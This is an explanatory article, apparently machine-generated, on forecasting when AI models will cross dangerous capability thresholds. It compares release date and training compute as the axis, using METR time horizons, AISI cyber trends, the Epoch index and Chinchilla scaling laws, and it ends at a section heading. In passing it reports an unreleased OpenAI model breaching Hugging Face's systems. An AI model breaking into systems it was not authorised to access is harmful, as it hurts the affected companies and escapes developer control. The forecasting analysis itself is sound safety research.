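# Release date or training compute: choosing the axis for dangerous capability forecasts

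## How a capability trend gives a date for crossing a threshold

A dangerous capability forecast estimates when AI models will become able to do something that could cause severe harm, such as guiding an amateur through making a biological weapon or breaking into well-defended computer systems without human help. Forecasters often do this by extending a trend. They fit a line or curve to the test scores of past models and continue it until it reaches a level that someone has judged dangerous. The date when it reaches that level is the crossing date.

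A plot of a capability trend puts models' scores on the vertical axis. Many forecasters put release date on the horizontal axis, but they can use training compute instead, since models trained with more compute tend to score higher. The choice affects the slope of the trend and whether the plot gives a date at all.

### Thresholds, and who wants a date for them

A dangerous capability threshold is a stated level of ability at which a developer or a government has decided in advance to take extra precautions. OpenAI's safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for each kind of danger it covers. In biology, a model reaches High when it gives a novice, defined as anyone with a basic technical background in the field, meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered. In cybersecurity, a model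 reaches High when it removes the bottlenecks that keep attackers from working at scale, for example by automating a whole attack on a reasonably hardened target. One way to reach Critical in cybersecurity is to find unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems, and write working exploits for them, without human intervention.

The date matters because each level brings new duties. OpenAI requires safeguards against misuse before it releases a model at High. At Critical, it requires them during development and commits to halt development until it has worked out which safeguards would be good enough. Safeguards take time to design, so a company that first learns of a crossing from its own test results learns of it late. OpenAI wrote in August 2026 that it had published its first framework in December 2023, well before models came near these levels, to plan its response as the capabilities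 emerged.

Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reported that GPT-5 scored 27% in August on a capture-the-flag exercise, a hacking test in which the player breaks into a practice system to find hidden text, and that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. OpenAI warned that it expected later models to continue on this trajectory, and it prepared as though each of them could reach the High cyber threshold. Two scores three months apart are thin evidence of a trend, but capability did keep rising. On 1 September 2026, less than nine months after the warning, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the company's model Astra had met the Critical cyber threshold.

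The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) exists to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* tracks, among other things, the length of cyber tasks that models can complete without help. The institute says readers should not treat the report as a forecast, because its tests leave out much of what determines a capability's real-world effect. Anyone who extends the trend into the future has to justify doing so.

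OpenAI defines its thresholds in words, so a forecaster has to choose a score to represent each one, such as 90% on a certain set of hacking tasks, before a trend can give a crossing date. The date is only as good as that judgement. The definitions can also change. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company is rewriting its framework after one of its unreleased models breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI has also suggested numerical thresholds in *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposes that developers base shared thresholds mainly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and show that they have sufficient safeguards before they go past each one.

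### Collecting the scores

Forecasters mostly use two kinds of score. A pass rate is the share of tasks in a fixed test that a model completes, like the 27% and 76% above. A time horizon is the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled human would take.

The time horizon comes from METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, timed skilled professionals on most of some 170 software and research tasks, which ranged from a second to 30 hours. They then had each model attempt each task about eight times and fitted a curve to its successes and failures:

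p = σ(β · (log h − log t)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here p is the model's chance of success and t is the time a person needs for the task. The fit gives two values for each model, h and β, where β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon comes from the same curve and is four to six times shorter.

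METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes a model's time horizon as a measure of how difficult a task it can manage. Despite the name, a two-hour horizon does not mean that the model works for two hours. The page notes that AI agents typically finish the tasks they complete several times faster than people do, and warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with METR's current tasks.

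Nguyen and Fithian (2026) re-estimated the horizons from METR's public data in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and pointed out that the models' release dates are used only to plot the horizons, not to calculate them. A horizon describes a model's performance on a set of tasks, so the same horizons can be plotted against another variable.

Forecasters usually fit the trend only to frontier models. If the axis is release date, these are the models that scored higher than every model released earlier. If the axis is training compute, they are the models that scored higher than every model trained with less compute. The danger begins with the first model that can do the harmful thing, so including small or cheap models that trail the best ones would only lower the trend line. This leaves few points to fit, and Kwa and colleagues had 12 frontier models to cover six years.

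### Choosing the horizontal axis

Researchers measure the compute behind a model in FLOP, each of which is a single arithmetic operation, such as one multiplication. Pre-training is the long first stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large collection of writing. Post-training is any training that follows, such as reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers or completed tasks. Inference is running the finished model, and a model that reasons at length before answering uses more compute at this stage. "Training compute" usually means only the FLOP used in pre-training.

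Forecasters have four main candidates for the axis:

- The release date is the day on which the developer announced the model or opened it to the public.
- Training compute is the number of FLOP that the developer used to train the model.
- Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the accumulated gains from better methods, so that a model trained more cleverly counts as though it had used more.
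- A model's rank, or its general capability score, is its standing relative to other models across many tests or comparisons.

Compute axes are logarithmic, so equal distances represent equal multiples. An earlier version of METR's paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) estimated that the compute behind the most impressive language models grew at least 10,000-fold between GPT-2 in 2019 and early 2025. On a linear axis running up to the largest of these models, a model with a hundredth of its compute would sit one percent of the way along, crowded together with all its predecessors. On a logarithmic axis, a 10,000-fold range spans four equal steps of a factor of ten, each called an order of magnitude.

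### Choosing the curve, fitting it and reading off the date

The shape of the curve depends on the kind of score. Time horizons have no upper limit and have grown by multiplication, so METR fits an exponential. In practice this means a straight line through the logarithm of the horizon:

log h = α + β · (release date)

The β here is the slope of the trend over time and is unrelated to the β in the success curve. Dividing log 2 by this slope gives the doubling time. METR also tried a straight line through the raw horizons and a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date, but the exponential fitted much better. METR rejects an S-shaped curve, which would allow for an eventual slowdown, because the data contain no slowdown yet. The early part of an S-curve looks just like an exponential, so small differences in the data could put its ceiling almost anywhere.

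Pass rates are different, because no model can complete more than 100% of the tasks. A straight line would sail past that limit. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, therefore use the S-curve y = σ(a·x + b), where y is the pass rate and x is the position on the horizontal axis. The curve rises slowly near zero, fastest at 50%, and slowly again near the top. To find where it reaches a threshold y*, the forecaster solves for x:

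x* = (ln(y* / (1 − y*)) − b) / a

For a threshold of 90%, the logarithm is ln 9, or about 2.2. The ceiling is an assumption. On RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research tasks where a score of 1 matches a human expert, Pimpale and colleagues set the ceiling at 1.67, an estimate of the best possible performance.

A crossing date should come with a range. Forecasters usually estimate the range by redrawing the data at random thousands of times, refitting the trend line each time, and measuring how widely the dates vary. The uncertainty it covers depends on what they redraw. Kwa and colleagues redrew tasks and runs. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of coding agents, instead redrew the models 10,000 times to date the arrival of horizons of 8, 40, 167 and 2,000 hours. Its ranges leave out uncertainty in METR's choice of tasks. Neither method accounts for a change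 in the trend's pace.

Even so, the ranges can be wide. In February 2025, Pimpale and colleagues forecast that the best agents would reach 90% on Cybench, a benchmark of cybersecurity tasks, around December 2026, with a 95% interval from April 2026 to April 2029. Their interval for reaching expert level on RE-Bench spanned nearly eight years, from August 2025 to May 2033.

### An invented example

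Suppose the best model today has a time horizon of 2 hours, and a forecaster has decided that 32 hours stands for the dangerous level. The horizon has to grow 16-fold, and 16 is 2 × 2 × 2 × 2, so it takes four doublings. If the trend over release dates has a doubling time of 8 months, the crossing is 32 months away. If the doubling time is 4 months, it is 16 months away. Counting from October 2026, that is June 2029 against February 2028. In general:

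time to crossing = doubling time × log₂(threshold ÷ current horizon)

The date depends more on the doubling time than on the estimate of today's horizon. If the forecaster overestimated today's horizon by a factor of two and it is really 1 hour, reaching the threshold takes one more doubling, which adds 8 months on the slow trend and 4 on the fast one. An error of a factor of two in the doubling time moves the date by 16 months, and by more if the threshold is further off.

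The earlier version of METR's paper worked through a real case with the same structure. OpenAI's model o1 had a horizon of 39 minutes, the doubling time was 218 days, and the threshold was one working month, or 167 hours. That is about eight doublings, which puts the crossing 4.8 years after o1's release. Halving the measured horizon would add 0.6 years, while doubling the doubling time would add another 4.8. The later version has somewhat different figures, but the crossing date is still more sensitive to the slope than to the measured horizon. The choice of horizontal axis matters because the slope is measured against it.

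METR trusts its current tasks only up to 16 hours. A forecaster could predict today when models will cross the 32-hour threshold, but nobody could confirm the crossing without longer tasks.

### When the axis is not a date

Suppose we plot the horizons of the same invented models against training compute and find that each tenfold increase in compute goes with two doublings of the horizon. The threshold is four doublings away, so the fit puts it at 100 times the compute of today's best model. The fit doesn't give a date for reaching that amount of compute.

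To get a date, the forecaster also has to forecast when some developer will train a model with 100 times as much compute. If the largest training runs grow tenfold every 16 months, the crossing comes in 32 months, the same as on the slower date trend. The two agree because the date trend combines two rates: the horizon doubles twice for every tenfold increase in compute, and compute grows tenfold every 16 months, so the horizon doubles every 8 months. But if growth in compute slows to tenfold every 24 months, the crossing moves out to 48 months, even though the relation between compute and horizon has not changed.

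The other axes also need a second forecast. For effective compute, it has to cover both how fast training runs grow and how fast methods improve. For a general capability score, it has to cover how fast the best score will rise. Pimpale and colleagues built their Cybench forecast this way, using Elo ratings, which are computed from people's choices between two models' answers. They first fitted a straight line to frontier models' Elo ratings over time, which ties the forecast to calendar dates. They then fitted an S-curve relating Elo to the pass rate.

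Using training compute to predict a crossing date takes two forecasts, one of compute over time and one of capability at a given level of compute, and either can be wrong. The case for doing so is that, as Pimpale and colleagues concede, there is no inherent reason for a release date to influence performance. They suspect that it predicts performance because it is a proxy for better methods and growing compute. A forecaster who fits capability against compute directly can estimate how the crossing date would change if compute grew faster or slower, which a single trend line over dates doesn't allow. However, the training FLOP of most frontier models are no longer public, and Pimpale and colleagues used only release dates for their forecasts of agents.

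## Release date as the axis

Developers have trained later models with more compute and better methods, put them through more post-training, and let them use more inference compute on each task. Release date therefore roughly tracks the combined effect of all four changes. Extending a trend over release dates assumes that this combined effect will keep growing at the same pace as in the fitted period.

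The four are hard to separate, even where the trend changes most. The research institute Epoch AI, in *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), found that progress on three of four capability measures sped up when reasoning models arrived. These models write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. Over the same few months, developers also used more reinforcement learning in post-training and more compute at inference. Epoch AI acknowledges that "reasoning" is a loose label for several changes that came at about the same time.

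Forecasters use release dates mainly because they are public. In the data behind its capability index, Epoch AI lists dates for more than 200 models from over 20 organisations, including companies that keep their training compute secret. Dates are also comparable across developers, so forecasters can fit one trend line to models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Extending that line gives a projected date for crossing a capability threshold, without a separate forecast of how training compute will grow.

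### METR's doubling times

The best-known trend over release dates is METR's. Kwa and colleagues first reported that the 50% time horizon of frontier models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, with a 95% interval from 171 to 249 days. When they fitted only models from 2024, the horizon doubled about every three months, but they judged that no extrapolation from such a short series would be robust. They therefore wrote very short tasks, some of which take a person only a few seconds, to extend the series back to GPT-2 in 2019.

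In January, METR (2026) published new estimates for 14 models, using 228 tasks instead of the original 170. The table below compares the doubling times from the old and new tasks for three fitting windows. The last two columns are calculated from the new doubling times. Claude Opus 4.5 came out on 24 November 2025 with a measured horizon of 320 minutes, and the crossing dates show when the horizon would reach 167 hours, or one working month, five doublings later.

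| Models in the fit | Doubling time, 170 tasks | Doubling time, 228 tasks | Growth per year | 167-hour crossing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6× | July 2028 |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9× | September 2027 |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17× | February 2027 |

The crossing date moves by 17 months depending on the year the fit begins. The longest window has the most data, but it includes years when developers built models differently. The shortest window reflects the recent pace but contains few models, and METR gave no interval for it. Still, the three-month doubling that Kwa and colleagues declined to extrapolate lasted through 2025.

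The choice of tasks also affects the slope. On the new tasks, the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55% and Claude Opus 4.5's by 11%, which makes the line steeper. METR thinks the new tasks come from a slightly different range of difficulty. It had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or longer, and it relied on estimates for the other 26. In a METR note from January 2026, one of the paper's main authors passed on a colleague's warning that a systematic error in those estimates could lead METR to misjudge how much progress sped up in 2025.

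In March 2026 METR removed a mistaken penalty on steep success curves from its fitting procedure. The penalty had made every curve a little too shallow and inflated the 50% horizons of the strongest models. Removing it lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% (METR, 2026), but the slope of the trend hardly changed. Dror Poleg, who charts METR's results file on his website, gives fitted doubling times of about 188 days for all years and 129 days since 2023, with newer models included. A 20% cut in a horizon is about a third of a doubling, or about six weeks of progress at the faster rate.

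*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis from November 2026, also found that the slope was more reliable than any single horizon. It allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times, which METR treats as exact, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people's times, however, would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Such an error multiplies every horizon by the same amount, so it shifts the whole line without changing its slope, but an error that grows with task length would change the slope. That could happen if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, which ErnestScribbler lacked the data to check.

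METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) introduced them on 20 November. According to MIT Technology Review's account, relayed by Newsroom America in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but models did worse on tasks that call for judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the evaluations useful. The exponential trend is therefore best supported for work that a computer can check. Forecasters have much less reason to extend it to a threshold that depends on judgement, such as judgement about which research to pursue.

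### The UK institute's cyber trend

AISI fits the same kind of line to cybersecurity tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a self-contained system. It uses the 80% time horizon and limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens (the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes), which lowers the scores of recent models most. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports two AISI estimates of the doubling time: 8 months, made in November 2025, and 4.7 months, made in February 2026 and covering the period since late 2024. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends.

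AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5, released at the end of September 2025, would succeed 80% of the time on cyber tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. Reaching eight-hour tasks at the same success rate takes about five more doublings. That would happen in early 2029 if each doubling took 8 months, or around the end of August 2027 if each took 4.7 months. By May 2026, Mythos Preview had completed all six of AISI's tasks longer than eight hours on every attempt.

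Six tasks are a weak basis for estimating a long horizon. AISI has only a few human timings for them, and notes that a larger set might include long tasks that are easier or harder for models. The longest task takes 12 hours, so the tests cannot show at what length Mythos Preview would begin to fail, and the upper end of its estimated horizon is almost unbounded. AISI does not know whether the two models' results are an isolated jump or the beginning of a faster trend.

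The institute also checked whether the 4.7-month figure depended on any one model. Leaving out one model at a time gave doubling times between 4.1 and 5.0 months. This narrow range means that the past points agree with one another, but it is not a forecast range, and the next two models landed far above the line.

AISI saw some support for its own estimate in METR's software results. Using METR's 80% horizons from OpenAI's o1-preview onward, it calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months, or 4 months with Mythos Preview included. The tasks are different, so the agreement is some evidence that the fast pace isn't peculiar to one test. But both fits use largely the same developers and release dates, so both lines would steepen if several companies happened to release strong models close together.

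### The yearly rise of the Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one general capability score. The best score to date has risen roughly in a straight line, so Epoch AI reports points per year instead of a doubling time. The best score among reasoning models has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. The best score among non-reasoning models rose by 6 points a year between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-4.5 in February 2025.

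If a forecaster sets a threshold 10 points above today's best model, the faster rate of 14 points a year reaches it in under nine months and the slower rate in twenty. Forecasts from the faster trend are also quite uncertain. In Epoch AI's data, collected on 1 September 2026, that trend reaches about 170 points on 1 January 2027, with a 90% interval of 166 to 176 for the next frontier model. That ten-point range equals almost nine months of progress at the faster rate.

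Epoch AI also checked whether the way it prepared the dated points could have produced the acceleration. If an analyst records the best public score on each day, the score stays flat between releases and lags behind developers' progress. When developers begin to release more often, the lag shrinks, which looks like faster progress. Epoch AI tried four versions of the data, including one that draws a straight line from each record score to the next, and its main conclusions held in all four.

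The fourth measure in Epoch AI's study, an index built from a benchmark called WeirdML, did not accelerate. WeirdML gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers have not aimed their recent reinforcement learning at this kind of setting, but it also had only about a year of earlier data for detecting a change. The three measures that accelerated consist largely of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers.

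### Which date counts

Kwa and colleagues define a model's release date as the day its developer first publicly announced it. This is clear enough for most models, but some cases are awkward. OpenAI had withdrawn the original GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, so METR tested later models that OpenAI advertised as equivalent and plotted them at the originals' dates. Epoch AI's data include a model labelled "GPT-4 Turbo (Nov 2023)" with a release date of 25 January 2024. This mismatch doesn't affect the frontier fit, which excludes the model because its score is just below GPT-4's.

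Before the public can use a model, the developer finishes training it, staff begin using it, outside evaluators may test it, and a few customers may get early access. If every model took the same number of months to go through these steps, the choice of date would shift the trend line sideways but hardly affect its slope, and the crossing date would refer to whichever event the forecaster had picked. The slope changes when the delay grows or shrinks, for instance because companies hold back their strongest models for longer.

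One model name can cover versions of different ability, as Mythos Preview does. AISI tested the model before deployment and then received a newer checkpoint, a version saved later in the model's development. The newer checkpoint completed both of AISI's cyber ranges, simulated company networks that a model has to attack in many steps. It solved one in 6 of 10 attempts and the other, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10. METR labels its data point "Claude Mythos Preview (early)". A forecaster who plots the newer results at the model's announcement date assigns that date an ability that the version tested before deployment had not shown.

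Unreleased models also complicate forecasts based on release date. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal data, much of which Anthropic redacted from the public version. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reported METR's finding that scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic had published a figure of 1.7 times in the documentation for its model Haiku 5.5. METR's figure was higher because it included newer models that Anthropic had not yet released.

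The gap between 1.7 and 1.9 is well within the uncertainty, but the added models also bear on the shape of the trend. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that the public models alone are consistent with a single jump in capability at Mythos, followed by a return to the old pace. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up its own development.) With the internal models added, he thinks the single-jump reading no longer fits and progress has sped up. A single jump brings every future crossing forward by the same number of months, while a steeper slope brings distant crossings forward by more than near ones.

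The right date depends on the danger being forecast. Outside attackers cannot use a model until they have access to it, so a forecast of public misuse should use the date of wide release. OpenAI's Critical level requires safeguards during development, so a forecast of when a model will reach that level should use the date of first internal use. A trend over release dates would put that point too late by the length of the gap between a model's first internal use and its release.

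Developers can avoid the problem by dating measurements by the month of use, as OpenAI's *Research acceleration* does in its November 2026 update. It estimates that, among research tasks inside the company that would take a person two to four hours, the share that agents completed on their own rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. An outsider could not have assembled this series, and it reflects changes in how staff worked with the agents as well as changes in the models.

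In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares OpenAI's internal data with extensions of METR's trend and with AI 2027, a scenario of very rapid AI progress. He finds that the length of real research tasks OpenAI's agents could complete with 80% success grew far more slowly from June to October than in either projection. This is a serious objection to using METR's trend to predict when research will be automated, although five months is a short period for estimating a growth rate. The discrepancy comes from the tasks being measured, so changing the horizontal axis would not remove it.

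Published measurements also lag behind model releases. Google released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025, and METR added its time horizon on 3 February 2026, 77 days later. METR plots each point at the release date, so the delay doesn't distort the finished trend line, but a forecaster working in January didn't have that point. Some models never get a time horizon. METR warns readers not to treat its list as a complete record of the most capable models, and after its May 2026 update it still had no time horizon for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 or Grok 4.3.

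### How one late date changes a short fit

The effect of an uncertain release date can be calculated from METR's January figures. These include four models from 2025 that each set a new record on METR's list: Claude 3.7 Sonnet (60 minutes, released 24 February), o3 (121 minutes, 16 April), GPT-5 (214 minutes, 7 August) and Claude Opus 4.5 (320 minutes, 24 November). The release dates are from Epoch AI. A straight line fitted to the logarithms of the four horizons against release date gives a doubling time of 120 days.

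Suppose, as an invented example, that Claude Opus 4.5 should be dated 90 days earlier, because the company had the model by then, or 90 days later, because wide access came only then. The table shows the refitted lines with and without GPT-4, which was released in March 2023 and which METR put at 3.5 minutes.

| Date given to Claude Opus 4.5 | Doubling time, four models | 167-hour crossing | Doubling time with GPT-4 | 167-hour crossing |
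|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days earlier | 86 days | November 2026 | 145 days | October 2027 |
| 24 November 2025 | 120 days | June 2027 | 151 days | December 2027 |
| 90 days later | 166 days | April 2028 | 159 days | March 2028 |

With four models, moving one release date by three months moves the crossing by seven or ten months, depending on the direction, because the last point in a short series strongly affects the slope. Adding one model from two years earlier cuts the effect to two or three months, but it also slows the trend because the line now includes a period of slower growth. A forecaster who wants a recent slope has to accept this sensitivity.

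Errors in the horizons have a similar effect. METR's 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.5 ran from 170 to 729 minutes. If its true horizon were 640 minutes and the other three were right, the four-model doubling time would fall from 120 days to 85, almost the same drop as when the release date moves 90 days earlier. The models share some of this error, so comparisons between them are more reliable than any single interval suggests. An uncertainty of a few weeks in the release date therefore matters little next to the noise in the scores, but an uncertainty of several months matters as much as a doubling of the horizon.

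### Why the line rises, and what would bend it

The periods covered by Epoch AI's two trend lines overlap from September 2024 to February 2025. On 27 February 2025, when GPT-4.5 came out, the line for reasoning models was at about 144 points and the line for other models was at about 136. The gap came from how developers had built the models and how much computation the models did before answering. A plot with only dates on its horizontal axis doesn't show these differences.

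In the Anthropic assessment, METR needed compute records, internal benchmark scores, staff surveys and interviews to find the cause of the company's acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and it attributed most of the current acceleration to the use of AI in research. Infobae gives METR's estimate as about 80%, with a great deal of uncertainty. If the whole speed-up had come from larger training runs, the scores would have followed the same path over time, but the outlook would be different. A trend that depends on larger runs slows when money or chips run short, while one that depends on AI assistance could speed up as the assistants improve.

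The data don't determine the shape of the curve either. Epoch AI compared eight candidates, from a single straight line to a hyperbola, by fitting each to earlier models and scoring its predictions for later ones. Separate straight lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models did best overall on the three measures that had sped up. On any one measure, however, several upward-bending curves did about as well, and their forecasts diverge quickly after the last data point. METR's January note gives an example of how much this can matter. In a model by the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, one parameter sets how sharply the growth of time horizons speeds up. Changing it moves the arrival of an AI that can automate coding from 2028 to as late as 2050.

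To estimate how much a chip shortage or a pause in training would delay the crossing of a capability threshold, a forecaster has to estimate how much each input contributes to capability, because release dates alone are not enough.

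## Training compute as the axis

Researchers have measured the effect of training compute on models more directly than that of any other input. A developer can train the same kind of model with ten times the compute and see how much it improves, but cannot repeat a training run with a different release date. Researchers have run the compute experiment on hundreds of models, and the improvement is regular enough to describe with formulas called scaling laws. Compute is therefore one cause of a model's ability, and release date is only a proxy for such causes.

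For most language models, researchers calculate training compute from the model's size, counted in parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), and the amount of training text, counted in tokens. With N parameters and D tokens, the compute is approximately

C ≈ 6 · N · D

When the model reads a token, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter, for a total of about six. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) compared this estimate with a fuller count for six models and found differences of at most 10%.

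### From compute to loss

During pre-training, a model gives a probability to every token that could come next. Its loss is the average of −log(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that did come next, so a better predictor has a lower loss. Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They fitted this formula to the final losses:

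L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

- E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because nobody can predict text with certainty.
- A / N^α is the extra loss from having too few parameters.
- B / D^β is the extra loss from having seen too little text.

The other letters are fitted constants, and the published values turned out to be wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the original data points from a figure and found that the formula fitted them poorly with the published constants. The original fitting program had stopped too early, and rounding β to two digits made the errors worse. Their own fit gave E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, α = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and β = 0.3658.

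With these constants, and the best split of compute between parameters and tokens, every tenfold increase in compute removes about a third of the remaining loss above E. This proportion is the same at any scale, which gives forecasters a reason to expect a smooth trend on this axis.

### Why forecasters adjust the compute figure

Two models can use the same compute and still differ in loss, because their developers divided it differently between model size and training data. DeepMind trained Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues used about the same compute to train Chinchilla, a model a quarter of the size, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla did better across a wide range of tests. On the computer security questions in MMLU, a broad exam for language models, it answered 76% correctly, compared with Gopher's 65%. Hoffmann and colleagues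 also changed some details of the training software, so the split may not explain the whole difference.

Uneven splits between model size and training data also became common in the other direction. Small models cost less to run, so developers often train them on far more text than their size calls for. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that the usual rule of about 20 tokens per parameter minimises only the training loss for a fixed training budget. A company that expects to serve millions of users also has to consider the cost of running the model.

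To put such models on a common footing, Pimpale and colleagues replace raw compute with scaled compute, a method they take from David Owen. Scaled compute is the least compute that would reach the same loss, according to the formula, if the developer had split it in the best way. At the best split, shifting a little compute from parameters to tokens or back no longer lowers the loss. That happens when

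α · A / N^α = β · B / D^β

Since α and β are nearly equal, the size term and the data term should be nearly equal as well.

### Scaled compute for Llama 3 8B

Meta (2024) released Llama 3 in April 2024. One version had 8 billion parameters. By Meta's own estimate, about 200 billion tokens would have been the best match for that size, but the model kept improving as the company trained it on up to 15 trillion. With the corrected constants, the calculation goes as follows:

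1. The raw compute is 6 × 8 billion × 15 trillion, or 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP.
2. The size term of the formula is 0.173 and the data term is 0.032. Nearly all the avoidable loss comes from the model being small, and together the terms put it 0.205 above E.
3. A model with the best split would have the same total of 0.205, divided into 0.105 for size and 0.100 for data.
4. Solving each term for its unknown gives N = (482.01 / 0.105)^(1/0.3478), about 34 billion parameters, and D = (2085.43 / 0.100)^(1/0.3658), about 640 billion tokens.
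5. The scaled compute is 6 × 34 billion × 640 billion, or 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP.

The scaled figure is less than a fifth of the raw one. The table gives the same calculation for four models. The figures for the largest, Llama 3.1 405B, come from *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), which describes the model's size as roughly right for its compute budget.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Raw compute (FLOP) | Scaled compute (FLOP) |
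|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ | 2.5 × 10²³ |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10²³ | 5.9 × 10²³ |
| Llama 3 8B | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10²³ | 1.3 × 10²³ |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 3.6 × 10²⁵ |

The adjustment changes the slope of a trend. The two Llama models are 1.7 orders of magnitude apart on the raw axis and 2.4 apart on the scaled axis, so a line through their scores is about 30% less steep after scaling. The line therefore reaches any threshold above both models at a higher level of compute.

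The scaled figure for Llama 3 8B is uncertain. Using Hoffmann and colleagues' original, unrounded constants gives 2.9 × 10²³ FLOP, more than twice as much. Meta also used 30 times as many tokens as the largest run used to fit the formula, and *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the formula predicts losses less well the further it has to extrapolate in compute. The formula's advice on how to split compute between parameters and tokens is more reliable, and *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that it holds up well when the assumptions change. But scaled compute also depends on the predicted loss.

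Many recent models are sparse, meaning that they use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. The best split for them is probably quite different. A LessWrong comment under *How to update if pre training is dead* suggests it might be 240 tokens per active parameter for a very sparse model. A forecaster who applies the constants above to such a model would wrongly treat it as heavily overtrained.

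### From loss to test scores

A scaling law predicts how well a model guesses the next token, but a forecaster wants to know when a model will be able to carry out a cyberattack. No theory connects next-token prediction to that ability precisely enough to give a number, so forecasters have to estimate the connection from data, usually by fitting an S-curve to test scores with the logarithm of compute on the horizontal axis.

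In *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2024), Owen used scaled compute to predict performance on BIG-Bench, a large, varied collection of tasks. According to Pimpale and colleagues' summary, compute predicted models' combined performance but not their performance on individual tasks. This is a problem for dangerous capability forecasts because a threshold such as finding and exploiting unknown software flaws concerns one narrow group of tasks. Jumps and stalls on individual tasks tend to cancel out in an average over many tasks, but they may not within such a group.

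Some of the scatter may come from mixing models that don't belong on the same line. Owen fitted models from different families together, as Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, pointed out. A family is a set of models that one developer trained in the same way at different sizes, such as the 7, 13 and 70 billion parameter versions of Llama 2. They collected 77 models from 21 families and gave each a general capability score based on several benchmarks. For the families whose compute they could work out, the relation was close to

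S = θ · log C + ν

where S is the score and C is the training compute. Within a family, the line fitted very well, with an R² above 0.9 (an R² of 1 means that the line passes through every point). But θ and ν differ between families, so one developer may get a higher score than another from the same compute, and may also gain more from each further order of magnitude. The R² is less impressive than it sounds, because a family typically contains only three to five models.

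Ruan and colleagues then tested whether compute could predict the performance of larger models from that of smaller ones. They used four BIG-Bench tasks on which earlier researchers had seen scores stay near chance and then rise abruptly with scale. For the two tasks that did not involve arithmetic, they fitted curves to the 47 models with no more compute than the smallest Llama 2, about 8.4 × 10²² FLOP, and predicted the scores of the other 30. The curves based on compute had much larger errors than curves based on benchmark scores. They think this is probably because a FLOP does not add the same amount of capability in every model family.

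Fitting only frontier models removes much of the scatter, since model families that use compute inefficiently rarely set records. When Pimpale and colleagues did this, general capability lay close to a straight line against both scaled compute and release date, with an R² above 0.91 for each. Over those years, the best models were both newer and trained with more compute, so a good fit on either axis is weak evidence that it is the right one.

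### Hazardous knowledge and cyber skill

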